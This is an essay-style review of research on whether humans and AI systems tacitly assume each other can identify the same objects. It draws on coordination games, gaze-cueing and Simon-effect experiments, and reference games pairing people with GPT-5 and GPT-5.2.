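The researchers tested this by replacing a simulated partner halfway through a game with one that had different preferences. A version of the agent without the sharing step failed to update its belief and scored lower in the second half. This is good evidence of adaptation, but only between two AIs.

They also ran an online study in which 119 people each played a four-minute round with each of three agents. Teams with the adaptive agent scored higher than teams with either of the others. The researchers designed this agent to adapt to its human partner, and it probably did. But a team's score depends on both players, so an agent could also raise it by being easy for people to adapt to. The researchers didn't replace the human halfway through to see what the agent would do.

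Zhang and colleagues gave their agent an unfamiliar kitchen as well as an unfamiliar partner. They trained it in many computer-generated kitchens, alongside simulated partners taken from early, middle and late stages of those partners' own training. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, and doing this well required some forecast of the partner's moves. In the human test, 73 people each played with six different agents. Teams scored highest with the new agent, and participants rated it the most adaptive and found it less frustrating than the others. The score again depends on both players, while the ratings record how well people thought the AI adapted to them.

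The researchers then used a simple classifier to predict, from the agent's internal state, whether a simulated partner was at an early, middle or late stage. The classifier did better than chance, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. When the partner was a person, its output loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the person reported.

The agent's treatment of two pots comes closest to uptake. In one situation in the ring-shaped kitchen, the agent is holding an onion and can put it into the nearest pot or turn to an upper one. With a skilled simulated partner, it tends to use the nearest pot, since the partner will probably add an onion there too. With an unskilled one, it tends to turn to the upper pot, where its onion is the last one needed to start a soup. This difference comes from the partner's general skill, not from anything the partner did with those pots, so it is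 adaptation. Zhang and colleagues say that the internal state captures broad skill and not the partner's specific intentions. A test for uptake could compare how the agent acts with two equally skilled partners, one who keeps going back to the upper pot and one who keeps going back to the nearest.

Other measures reflect conduct more directly than the score does. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports fewer collisions per delivery and smoother coordination when people played with its agent. The focus was on how the AI adapts to the person, but a person can also prevent a collision by stepping aside.

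*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) found that pairs of people got better at Overcooked from one episode to the next, while pairs of one person and one AI stayed at about the same level. But the people in the mixed pairs tended to take over the deliveries instead of putting onions into pots. This is evidence that people responded to the AI, which the scores alone would not have shown. The change is probably adaptation, since it doesn't show that anyone treated a particular dish or pot differently because of what the AI had done with it.

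### What people think the agent is after

A person who infers an agent's intention may change her own plans as a result, and Yu and colleagues built an agent that takes this into account. By "intention" they mean the goal an agent is heading for, which is closer to the everyday sense of the word than to being directed at a thing. In their example, a person and an AI must each fetch one of two tools, an extinguisher and a hydrant, to put out a fire. The hydrant is nearer to the person. If she always takes the nearest tool, the AI has to make a long trip to the extinguisher. But if she watches the AI, it can head for the hydrant, and she will see this and fetch the extinguisher.

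Their model of the person uses Bayes' rule again. She starts with a probability for each possible goal and multiplies it by the probability of each move she sees, given that goal. Suppose she thinks two goals are equally likely, then sees three moves that are each twice as probable if the agent is heading for one of them. The odds are now 8 to 1 for that goal, so she should be about 89% sure of it. Her conclusion depends heavily on how she expects agents to move. Yu and colleagues assumed that she expects them to move as people do, and people don't always take the shortest path. In games with 190 people, a model trained on human play predicted 79% of the moves in new data, while a model based on shortest paths predicted 45%.

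Three hundred people watched an agent make between four and eight moves and guessed its goal. They were right 55 to 60% of the time, slightly better than chance, when the agent's training had not rewarded making its goal clear. They did much better with agents trained to make their goals easy to infer. The experiment cleanly measures how people respond to AI, because the agents' movements made the difference. But the people only watched, so it measured their judgements and not how they treated the agents.

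In the main experiment, 400 people each played thirty short games with one of five agents. On an eight-by-eight grid, the person could go to either of two blue goals and the agent to either of two green ones. Each colour had the same two shapes, such as a star and a triangle. The pair earned points if both reached the same shape without colliding. The agent that allowed for people's beliefs did better than the other four, including one that modelled only how people behave.

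Simulations help explain this result. With simulated people who read the agent's moves, the belief-based agent scored 0.77 and the behaviour-based one 0.66. With simulated people who ignored the agent, the belief-based agent scored lower than the behaviour-based one, 0.58 against 0.63. The belief-based agent should therefore have lost its advantage if the real participants had ignored it. Instead it did best, which is indirect evidence that they were responding to it. The experiment did not separately measure whether the agent's moves in a given game responded to that particular person.

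It wasn't quite uptake either. A participant may have headed for the blue star because the agent was heading for the green one, but then she treated one star differently because of what the agent was doing with another. The story about the fire does have the right structure, since the person leaves the only hydrant alone because the agent is going to use it. A version of the game with a single star that only one player could use would be a better test.

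Yu and colleagues note that their agent relies on models of people built from past data, which may stop fitting as people get used to working with AI. They suggest models that update during use. The agent that identifies strategies and the one built by Zhang and colleagues both do something like this, and Zhang's also copes with new kitchens. But both track the partner's strategy or skill, not what the partner believes the agent is trying to do. All these agents are small networks trained on a single game. An agent based on a language model could ask the other cook which way round she is going.

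In tests with people, all three projects compared different agents, but none compared an agent with a recording of itself. In Overcooked, a recording would stop fitting the game within seconds, with the recorded cook carrying onions to a pot that the person had already filled. The grid game is more promising for this test, because neither player moves any objects and each game ends after at most twenty moves. Researchers could record the belief-based agent playing with one person, then replay its moves to another person on the same grid. If people did just as well with the recording as with the live agent, they had probably done most of the adjusting in the live games themselves.

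## Do people tacitly assume that an AI system can intend the same things?

Somebody asks the writer of the grant proposal whether her agent understands the budget, and she answers that it is only a program predicting text. Then she types "fix the second one" to the agent. The table contains three mistakes, and she hasn't said where they are or that "one" means a mistake rather than a row. She acts as though the agent can work out which thing she has in mind.

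The same-entities condition concerns what her conduct takes for granted, but a questionnaire would have recorded only her answer. People's answers can also overstate what they believe. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, cites surveys in which most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious, and he distinguishes ten attitudes that might lie behind such a statement. A company may call its chatbot caring to sell it. A user may go along with the idea because it makes the conversation more fun, adopt it as a precaution, or believe it. Peters adds that someone can sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and still feel guilty after insulting one. The studies he reviews relied entirely on self-report, so they could not have detected this mismatch.

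The condition also doesn't require consciousness. The writer may doubt that the agent feels anything and still count on it to find the second mistake.

Looking for mental words in people's messages doesn't fully show what they tacitly assume. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) sets out a scheme for coding whether each user message attributes a mental state to an AI system. The scheme counts "Do you understand me?" as an explicit attribution. It would probably not count "Fix the second one", which mentions no mental state but depends heavily on the system picking out the right thing.

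Behavior can also mislead us about what people assume. People say "come on" to a car that won't start, and nobody concludes that they think the car can hear. They lose nothing if the assumption behind their words is false. If the writer typed "fix the second one" and went to lunch, that would be better evidence, because she would be risking a wrong budget if the system misunderstood her.

### Following a robot's gaze

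When somebody looks up at the ceiling, people nearby tend to look up too. Psychologists study this with *gaze-cueing* experiments. *Cultural differences in joint attention and engagement in mutual gaze* describes the standard design. A face on a screen looks straight ahead and then to one side. A target appears, either where the face is looking or somewhere else, and the participant responds as fast as possible. People usually respond faster when the target appears where the face is looking, and this difference in speed is called the cueing effect.

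The experiments in *I See What You Mean* used a human face and a robot face. Without special instructions, the robot's gaze had a smaller cueing effect than the human's. The robot's effect rose to about the human level when participants believed that a human was controlling it, and the human face's effect fell to about the robot's level when they believed that the face belonged to a mannequin. Cueing was roughly twice as large when participants had reason to think that a mind controlled the gaze.

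The pictures stayed the same, so the participants' beliefs must have made the difference. But they believed a person was operating the more effective robot. The result is good evidence that people follow a gaze more readily when they think somebody is looking, but it provides no evidence that they think a robot can look at things by itself.

The robot's gaze had some effect even when people didn't think someone was operating it. This doesn't show that they assumed the robot could see, because arrows also direct attention, which is why *Attentional cueing* compares them with gaze. Part of the effect may also come from how reliably the gaze predicts the target. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes an experiment by Abubshait and Wiese in which some faces looked towards the coming target half the time and others 80% of the time. The cueing effect depended on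 this reliability and not on whether the face was human or robotic. By contrast, Admoni and colleagues found no automatic cueing by two robots, but *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* notes that their experiment had only eight cued trials.

An experiment that reversed the roles is more relevant to the same-entities condition. Willemse, Marchesi and Wykowska (2018), in *Robot Faces that Follow Gaze Facilitate Attentional Engagement and Increase Their Likeability*, showed people photographs of two objects with an image of the humanoid robot iCub between them. The participant chose an object by looking at it. In one condition the robot then looked at the same object in 80% of trials, and in the second condition it looked at the other object in 80% of trials. People liked the robot more, and turned their attention back to it more readily, when it usually followed their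 choice.

Predictability can't explain this, because the robot was equally predictable in both conditions. People cared that the robot looked where they had looked. They may have taken it to be looking at the *object* they had chosen, or they may have enjoyed being copied, as people often do. Researchers could find out by swapping the two photographs just after the choice. If people then preferred a robot that looked at the chosen object in its new position, copying would not explain the preference.

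### Sharing a task with a robot

People who press a left button for squares and a right button for diamonds are slower to respond to a square when it appears on the right of the screen, although its position is irrelevant to the task. Psychologists call this the Simon effect. It normally disappears when a person has only one button and responds only to squares. But if a partner sits beside her and responds to the diamonds, the effect often comes back. She is slower when her square appears on her partner's side, as if his half of the task were partly hers.

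*Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine* recounts an experiment in which Stenzel and colleagues seated participants next to Tombatossals, a humanoid robot with two arms and cameras for eyes. They described the robot to one group as an intelligent, active agent and to another as a passive machine that acted deterministically. The effect appeared only in the first group. This looks like evidence that people can believe a robot is dealing with the diamonds, provided they think of it as an agent.

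A later experiment weakens that interpretation. The descriptions of Tombatossals differed in two ways, since an intelligent, active robot both causes its own movements and seems to intend something by them. Stenzel, Dolk and colleagues (2014), in *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality*, tried to separate these features using human partners, and concluded that the effect depends on whether the partner seems to cause the action. A person could therefore show the effect with a machine that she believes is pressing a button, without believing that it intends anything about the diamonds.

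The machine may not even have to seem humanlike. *Neuroimaging of the joint Simon effect with believed biological and non-biological co-actors* reports the effect when participants believed their partner was human and when they worked with a computer, but not when they worked alone. Some researchers nevertheless use the task as an implicit measure of how far people humanise a robot, as in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*. The task has the advantage that participants can't easily adjust their reaction times to fit their opinions. But a slower response on the partner's side shows at most that the participant is keeping track of the partner's action, and she can do that without taking the diamond to be there for the partner.

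### Wording things for a machine

Descriptions reveal more than reaction times because a speaker has to choose words that will let her partner find the thing she means. People who think they are describing unfamiliar images to a computer tend to mention literal, geometric features more often than they do with a human partner. They apparently expect a computer to find the same image, but by its geometry rather than by what it resembles.

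*Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested whether speakers also take into account what a machine can see. Sixty-one people and a speech agent, actually a set of recordings, took turns naming pictures on a grid for the other to pick out. Participants knew that some squares were visible only to them. When the target was a small bone, for example, the grid might have no other bone, a larger bone that both partners could see, or a larger bone that only the participant could see. Saying "the small bone" helps if the agent can see the larger one; otherwise "the bone" is enough.

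Participants said "small" far more often when there was a larger bone, whether or not the agent could see it. They used the word only slightly more often when the agent could see the larger bone too. The estimated odds were about twice as high in that case, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a fourfold one. So participants mostly described what they saw themselves and took the agent's view into account only a little.

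This doesn't mean that they doubted whether the agent could intend the bone, since people often forget what a human listener can see too. How they think of the machine also seems to matter. In an earlier study with the same kind of task, summarised in *IJHCS article published!* (2023), people relied more on their own point of view when they saw the computer as a tool than when they saw it as a partner in dialogue.

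Relying on one's own perspective can even be a sign of confidence in the machine. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, gave people spoken instructions that could be understood in two ways. If a partner across the table asks for the folder on the right, for example, the listener has to decide whose right the partner means. Listeners stuck to their own perspective more with a computer than with a person, and more with a computer that seemed modern than with one that seemed basic. In contrast, Duran and colleagues found in 2011 that listeners were more likely to take their partner's perspective if they thought the partner was a computer.

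Loy and Demberg suggest that people have come to expect more of computers and are more willing to leave perspective-taking to them. A listener who takes "right" to mean *her* right assumes that the computer has worked out where she is sitting. On this explanation, the people who made less effort to take the computer's perspective were assuming more about it. How much people adapt their perspective therefore can't by itself measure how strongly they assume that a machine can intend things. Both kinds of listener picked up the folder they thought the computer meant, though the task gave them little choice.

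Studies of conversations with language models have the same problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared messages people sent to human agents with those they sent to language-model assistants. The messages to humans were 14.5% more polite and formal and 5.3% more grammatically fluent, while those to assistants were shorter and more direct. The paper suggests that users see chatbots as less socially sensitive or less able to interpret nuance. That explains the lower politeness well, but people who doubt that a reader can interpret what they mean would normally write more. Users may instead write short messages because they assume, like someone who says "fix the second one", that the other party will work out the rest.

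*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined whether users also pick up a chatbot's way of writing. In logs of real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, people's wording moved towards the model's at rates broadly similar to those between people, though less than the model's moved towards theirs. People mostly do this without noticing, which makes it the right kind of evidence for something tacit, but it concerns the chatbot's style rather than the subject of the conversation. A user could pick up the word "certainly" from a chatbot without assuming that it can intend her budget.

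The puzzle task in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) does include shared objects. After a practice round, a person and an AI model solve four puzzles with recurring pieces. One helps while the other moves the pieces, with or without a shared view of the puzzle. The benchmark records which phrases for the pieces only the person uses, which only the AI uses, and which both use. The most telling case for the same-entities condition would be a person who switches from "that one" to "the blue piece with the notch" when the AI can't see her view. She would still be assuming that the AI can find the piece, though no longer that it can see what she sees.

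### Explaining what a robot does

The best-known questionnaire in this area is InStance, which Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Participants see pictures of the humanoid robot iCub in everyday situations and say whether a mental or a mechanical explanation fits better. If the robot reaches for a box, for example, they might weigh "it wants the box" against "its sensors detected the box". Participants in the original study leaned towards mechanical explanations but gave a fair number of mental ones too.

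Later work developed the questionnaire further, as in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, and looked for differences between people. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* reports an experiment in which a robot behaved either mechanically or in a more humanlike way. Pupil size, which increases with mental effort, helped predict how sensitive each person was to hints of humanlike behaviour.

InStance measures which explanation people prefer, and they can prefer a mechanical one without changing how they act. An engineer who knows exactly how iCub's sensors work may still hold out a box for it to take. Dennett's intentional stance is closer to the same-entities condition when people use it than when they report it. A chess player who protects her bishop against a computer because "it wants my bishop" is using the stance, even if she would choose a mechanical explanation on a questionnaire.

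People's questionnaire answers can also change quickly. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports the effects of five-minute videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video changed which mental capacities people said the models had. The other two changed how much people trusted the models and how they felt about them, but not which capacities they attributed to them. Ratings and behaviour differed in a similar way in the experiment with the small bone, where some participants heard an agent that said "uh" and "um" and others heard a fluent one. Jacka and colleagues found that ratings of the fluent agent's competence fell during the task while ratings of the hesitant agent's did not, but they found no clear difference in how participants worded their descriptions.

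### Two pointers on a scale

*TUX* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure "tacit understanding" between people and AI systems without questionnaires or conversation. It adapts the party game Wavelength, in which one player gives a clue to a hidden point on a scale, such as "fresh coffee" for a point near the hot end of hot–cold, and the others guess where the point is. In the adapted version, no player gives clues. The researchers showed 241 people cues such as "bungee jumping", on a scale from "stressful" to "thrilling". They told them that a like-minded peer had chosen the right place for each cue, and asked them to put a pointer where they guessed it was.

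Two hundred AI agents placed the same cues. Each agent was a language model with an invented biography. To create the biography, the researchers gave the model a short demographic profile and had it answer interview questions as that person. The agent could then draw on those answers as memories. People and agents also filled in the same questionnaires about their personality and how they make decisions. The researchers ran the 200 profiles on four fairly small models and based their main results on one, Qwen3-14B.

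The Tacit Understanding Index, or TUX, measures how close the two pointers are. If *h* is the person's position on a scale from 0 to 1 and *a* is the agent's, the similarity for one cue is 1 − |*h* − *a*|. The score is the average similarity over six cues. For example, if a person places bungee jumping at 0.9 and an agent places it at 0.6, the similarity for that cue is 0.7.

Li and colleagues matched each person with the agent whose questionnaire answers were most like theirs. These pairs scored 0.667 on average, compared with 0.651 averaged over all the agents. On the slider, which ran from −100 to 100, the pointers were about 67 points apart instead of 70. The difference is statistically reliable but small. Separate measures of personality and decision-making, together with the person's confidence, explained 19% of the variation in scores. Confident people scored lower, apparently because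 they put the pointer nearer the ends of the slider.

The scores are less impressive than they sound, because a pair can score well with no understanding at all. If two parties placed their pointers at random, with every position equally likely, the pointers would be a third of the scale apart on average, and the average score would be 0.667. An agent that ignored every cue and always chose the middle would average 0.75 with a partner who placed the pointer at random. Real placements aren't spread evenly, so neither number is a proper baseline for this experiment, and the comparison between matched and unmatched pairs doesn't depend on them.

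Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the person had assumed anything about the agent. Two strangers in different countries may both find large parties exhausting and put their pointers in the same place without knowing the other exists. A low score wouldn't be evidence against a shared world either, since two people can see the same party differently, just as the lecturer and his students saw the chalk differently.

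The participants did assume something about a partner, since guessing where a peer would put a party only makes sense if the peer can think about parties. But that assumption came from the instructions, and "like-minded peer" suggests a person. The agents answered from their own invented perspectives and weren't guessing what anyone else would choose. The task would be much more relevant here if researchers told half the participants that an AI system had chosen the places. If those participants moved their pointers for bungee jumping but not for a cue like "a coworker takes credit for your idea", that would show which things they think an AI system has a view of.

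### Humanlike, or social in another way?

If people do act as if AI systems can intend the same things as humans can, one explanation is *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human traits to things that aren't human. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare seeing a human mind in a chatbot's text to seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, only people could keep up a varied and relevant conversation, so readers easily see a human mind in varied, relevant text. Freire and colleagues add that readers may do this even when they know a machine wrote it.

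The Aarhus philosopher Johanna Seibt proposes *sociomorphing* instead. In a lecture published with Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be?*, she argues that people can treat a machine as a social partner without attributing human characteristics to it. Similarly, a shepherd who whistles to his dog about a particular sheep relies on the dog to find it, but doesn't think of the dog as a small person. Seibt also distinguishes working *alongside* someone from working *next to* something. Two colleagues with separate jobs work alongside each other if each recognises the other as a social agent. A warehouse worker who steps around a moving trolley is only working next to it. Seibt considers it an open question whether people will work alongside robots or only next to them.

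Both explanations predict that the writer will type "fix the second one", but they differ in what else she should expect. If she is projecting human traits, she should also expect an agent that can find the mistake to notice that she is in a hurry and to mind being interrupted. If she is sociomorphing, she should base her expectations on what the agent has shown it can do. Suppose she highlights the mistakes in yellow and then discovers that the agent reads the text but not the colours. A sociomorpher would start describing the mistakes in words and still rely on the agent for the text, while someone who was anthropomorphising would keep slipping back to "the yellow one", because a human colleague could see the colour.

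The evidence is mixed. Participants showed a Simon effect with the robot Tombatossals only when researchers described it in humanlike terms, which fits anthropomorphism. People who drop the politeness but keep asking an assistant for help seem to treat it only partly as they would a person, which fits sociomorphing better. The finding that listeners treat a modern computer differently from a basic one also fits sociomorphing better.

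The most detailed case is a chatbot called Day. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted with Day for a month, about 75 hours in all. The researchers then interviewed them and revealed the goals they had programmed Day to pursue in each conversation. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of the 22 had said Day had its own agenda. After the reveal, all of them went on using phrases such as "Day wanted depth".

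That persistence is not very surprising, because Day had a programmed goal of deepening the conversation, and "wanted" is a convenient way to say so. Participants' guilt after deliberately provoking Day is harder to explain without some projection, since people have no reason to feel guilty towards a partner they think can't mind. The researchers call this mixture "pragmatic anthropomorphism", in which people engage with the chatbot as a social actor while remembering that it is artificial. The same person may sociomorph when she wants her typing mistakes corrected and anthropomorphise when she has been rude to the chatbot.

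### If the assumption is wrong

Freire and colleagues define sociomorphing as the perception of *actual* non-human social capacities, so a sociomorpher is right about her partner by definition. Someone who anthropomorphizes a machine can credit it with abilities it lacks. Both can meet the same-entities condition on the person's side, because a mistaken assumption is enough, as with the voice from the radio play.

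Pretending that something is true does not count as tacitly assuming it, however. What would surprise a person is a good guide to what she really takes for granted. A child who pours tea for a doll treats the cup as something the doll can drink from, but she would be astonished if the doll picked it up. The writer, by contrast, would be annoyed if the agent didn't find the mistake. By this test, a user could pretend that a companion chatbot misses her and, in the same message, seriously assume that it can find the recipe she mentioned earlier.

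It also matters how much of the assumption is wrong. If the agent can't see the yellow highlighting, the writer is wrong only about how it can find the mistake. If no AI system can intend anything, she is wrong to assume that the agent can intend the mistake, the table or anything else she has pointed out to it. Telling her so might have little effect on how she types, because people don't hold tacit assumptions as opinions they can readily correct. Repeated failure probably would have an effect, since after the agent has changed the wrong figure five times, she will correct the right one herself.

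## Do AI systems treat people as able to intend the same things?

An AI agent's request doesn't by itself show that the agent assumes the recipient can identify what it refers to. After correcting a grant budget, an agent may write "please check the travel costs in row 7". The request would be pointless if the recipient couldn't find the travel costs, so the agent seems to assume that they can. But a printed form can carry the same request, and a form doesn't assume anything about its readers.

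A machine has a tacit assumption of this kind only if its behaviour depends on what its partner can see, know or pick out. Suppose the writer opens the proposal on her phone, where the table has no row numbers. An agent that allowed for this would write "the travel costs" instead of giving a row number. It would also have to do this without being told to consider her view. If the prompt tells it to think about what she can see, it may only be following an instruction, and the assumption may belong to whoever wrote the prompt.

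An agent can get the writer's view wrong and still meet the same-entities condition. The people who asked a speech agent for "the small bone" mostly ignored what the agent could see, yet they treated it as able to find the bone. If an agent adjusts its directions to the writer's view, that is still good evidence that it meets the condition, because there would be no point in adjusting directions for someone who couldn't follow them.

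Copying could also explain almost everything a language model does in conversation. People wrote the text it learned from, mostly for readers they expected to be able to identify the things they were writing about. A model could reproduce the signs of that expectation without having it. If it is copying, it should do well where human writing supplies a ready pattern, and worse where the right words depend on what has happened with its particular partner. But the two explanations can overlap, because a model that copied well enough how people adjust to their partners would also adjust to its own.

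### The ice skater

Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published the classic repeated reference game in 1986. Two people who couldn't see each other each had the same twelve tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes and have no ordinary names. One person, the director, described the figures in order, and the other, the matcher, arranged a second set to match. They could talk as much as they liked. They played six rounds with the same figures, in a new order each time.

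In the first round, a director might describe one figure as a person ice skating with both arms stretched out in front, and by the last round call it "the ice skater". Directors used about 41 words per figure at the start and about 8 at the end. Psychologists call such a name a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement between two partners about how to see a thing.

A director who calls a figure "the ice skater" relies on the matcher to have the figure, remember the earlier rounds and connect the two. The phrase would be little help to somebody who had just walked in. But the long first description already treats the matcher as able to find the figure, which is all the same-entities condition requires. Shortening it also shows that the director keeps track of how few words this matcher now needs. A partner who never shortened its descriptions would be tiresome to work with but could still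 meet the condition.

People also make mistakes at this at first. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports results from 83 typed games with twelve tangrams. In the first round, matchers who exchanged messages with the director were wrong 20% of the time, and those who stayed silent were wrong 23% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Random guessing would have been wrong about 92% of the time.

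### People and GPT-5

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of AI systems (OpenAI's GPT-5) and mixed pairs. Each pair saw ten tangrams five times and swapped the roles of director and matcher after every turn. The matcher couldn't ask questions, but after each choice both partners learned which figure the director had meant and which the matcher had picked. The instructions didn't reveal whether the partner was a person.

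| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy at the end | Words per description, first block | Words at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | between 20 and 58 | 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where two copies of GPT-5 began badly and became nearly perfect. They can't have understood all of each other's descriptions correctly from the start. They settled on wordings that worked and kept them at almost full length. GPT-5 and people both did much less well when paired with each other.

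In an exploratory analysis, directors tended to reuse more of the words from their previous description of a figure if it had led the matcher to the right one. This held when people directed people, when people directed GPT-5, and when GPT-5 directed its own copy. It didn't clearly hold when GPT-5 directed a person, the only one of these cases that bears on whether AI systems treat *people* as able to intend the same things.

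People and AI pairs also used different kinds of descriptions. People mostly named the figures after things they resembled. Only 5% of descriptions in AI pairs did this, and most listed shapes or combined shapes with resemblances. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they used a new prompt to instruct GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further over the game.

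With the new prompt, GPT-5's messages to people matched human ones in length and reused successful wording. Its partners took it for a human in 59% of cases, which was no different from guessing. Yet the mixed pairs were still far less accurate than pairs of people, and their descriptions overlapped less from one block to the next. The copying explanation would predict that a prompt could make GPT-5's descriptions look human and still leave much of the failure in place.

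GPT-5 may still have treated people as able to find the figures, though. A tourist who asks a local for "the church with the onion on top" may not be understood, but she assumes that the local can see the church. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to start with similar ways of interpreting what they see. If GPT-5 lacks that similarity, it is a poor guide to tangrams for people, even if it treats them as having the tangrams in front of them.

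Cameron Jones described the same contrast at a workshop in Montreal in March 2026. According to *Social Reasoning and the Ecology of Thought* (Samiei, 2026), he added that people may compensate for a model's weaknesses without realising it, because they are naturally cooperative. If so, success by a mixed pair is also weak evidence about the AI, since the person may have made the necessary assumptions for both of them.

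### Twelve baskets

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had partners match pictures of twelve baskets over four rounds. Both partners could type freely, which gave the matcher a chance to say what was unclear. Each partner kept the same role throughout. The AI was GPT-5.2, set to answer without a separate reasoning step so that it would reply quickly.

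Pairs of people improved from 80% accuracy to over 90% while using fewer words. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other combination and didn't improve. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points each round.

The transcripts suggest that this fall came from errors in describing the baskets rather than from a failure to keep track of the human partner. In later rounds GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket, which would mislead any matcher, however well the director understood him. GPT-5.2's reasoning effort setting may also have mattered. Pairs of AI systems fell from 92% to 77% over the four rounds in the main experiment, but finished at 100% in a small follow-up with reasoning effort set to high. The follow-up had at most two sessions at that setting, so it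 proves little, but it is a good reason not to treat the fall as typical of AI systems.

One pair, a human director and an AI matcher, spent four rounds on a basket shaped like a rabbit. The director called it "the front facing rabbit with red eyes", and the matcher asked whether it had little feet. The director began mentioning the feet, and by the last round wrote only that it was the front-facing rabbit with feet. The matcher confirmed "the front-facing rabbit with red eyes and little feet". Zeng and colleagues count this as a failure to adopt the shorter name. However, "red eyes" was the director's own phrase from two rounds before, so the matcher was using their history, though it didn't treat her shorter phrase as enough.

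### Telling a model to be brief

Copies of GPT-5 had improved with tangrams, while copies of GPT-5.2 had got worse with baskets. Some of the researchers from both projects worked together to find out why. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket sessions between AI systems, using GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5. They either asked the models to be concise but informative (the "implicit" prompt) or told them to shorten their descriptions as the rounds went on (the "explicit" prompt).

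| | Words per round, implicit prompt | Reduction with explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,251 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 710 | 76% |

With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5 got down to names such as "tall cylinder" and "bunny red eye". Its descriptions of all twelve baskets took 59 words in the first round and 33 in the fifth, or fewer than three words each, with 97.5% accuracy. The model can plainly produce short names that work, at least for another copy of itself. It just doesn't do so unless somebody spells it out. (The two prompts also differed in other ways, including the format of the answers, so the instruction to shorten may not explain the whole difference.)

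A person says "the ice skater" because she and her partner have been through it in earlier rounds. GPT-5.5 said "bunny red eye" because its prompt told it to cut words, and it would presumably have done the same for a partner who had forgotten every earlier round. Its short label is therefore weak evidence of a tacit assumption about what its partner remembers. Long descriptions are also harder to interpret in models, because people have to type and so have a reason to be brief that models lack. A model that writes 60 words where 3 would do may be able to track what its partner remembers but have no motive to save words. Its failure to shorten shows less about its assumptions than a person's would.

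A better test would measure whether the wording, whatever its length, depends on the partner. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tried this with a control they call a pseudo-dyad. They combined a round from one pair with a round from another, about the same figure and at a similar stage of the game, as if the speakers had been partners. Both speakers knew the figure but had never talked to each other. If real partners share more wording than these invented pairs do, the extra overlap must come from their history together.

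Among people, real partners used a phrase from the pair's shared vocabulary in about one turn in five. The odds of this were nearly seven times higher for them than for invented pairs, whose members had never interacted. Copies of GPT-5 used such a phrase in 98% of turns, whether the pairs were real or invented.

This is the best evidence for the copying explanation, because it shows that overlap that looks like agreement between partners can arise without any contact between them. But the test was also biased against GPT-5 in two ways. First, its turns averaged 59 words, compared with 7 for people, and two long descriptions of a figure will nearly always have something in common. With scores already at 98%, real partners had hardly any room to do better. Second, the "strangers" were copies of one model, whereas two human strangers are different people. Pairing GPT-5 with other companies'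 models would be fairer. Wang and colleagues did find a modest difference when they measured how much shared wording the copies used from round to round, so history may have had some effect.

### Asking which one

When a speaker writes "fix the second one", the agent sometimes can't work out what she means and must guess or ask. If it asks "do you mean the second row or the second mistake?", it treats her as someone who has a particular thing in mind and can identify it more clearly. Such a question is therefore good evidence for the same-entities condition, provided that the request is ambiguous.

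Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for such questions in the puzzle task with recurring pieces. A human helper sees the pattern, and an AI worker sees 24 similar-looking pieces. In the version they studied, the helper can't see what the worker does. When the helper asks for "the pink piece" and there are several, only the worker can notice the problem.

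The researchers asked three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, to state how likely each piece was to be the one the helper meant. They summed up the answers as *entropy*, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. If piece *i* has probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>

and a model torn equally between *n* pieces has an entropy of ln *n*. With very detailed instructions the entropy was 1.29, which is like hesitating between three or four pieces. With vague ones it was 2.77, which is like hesitating between sixteen, and the error rate went from 0% to 77%. So the models could report that a vague instruction left them unsure. They were much worse at noticing look-alikes. Adding confusable pieces raised errors from 19% to 50% and barely changed the reported uncertainty.

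The models rarely acted on any of this in the game. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the helper's instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%, with GPT-5.5 in between. Often the worker repeated the helper's vague phrase back to her and placed a piece. An agent that took account of the hidden board would have described the piece it had chosen, since the helper had no other way of finding out.

The researchers asked which piece the helper meant, which presupposes that she meant one, so the model's stated probabilities are not evidence that it tacitly assumed this. Clarification questions that the model asked unprompted could be evidence, but they were rare.

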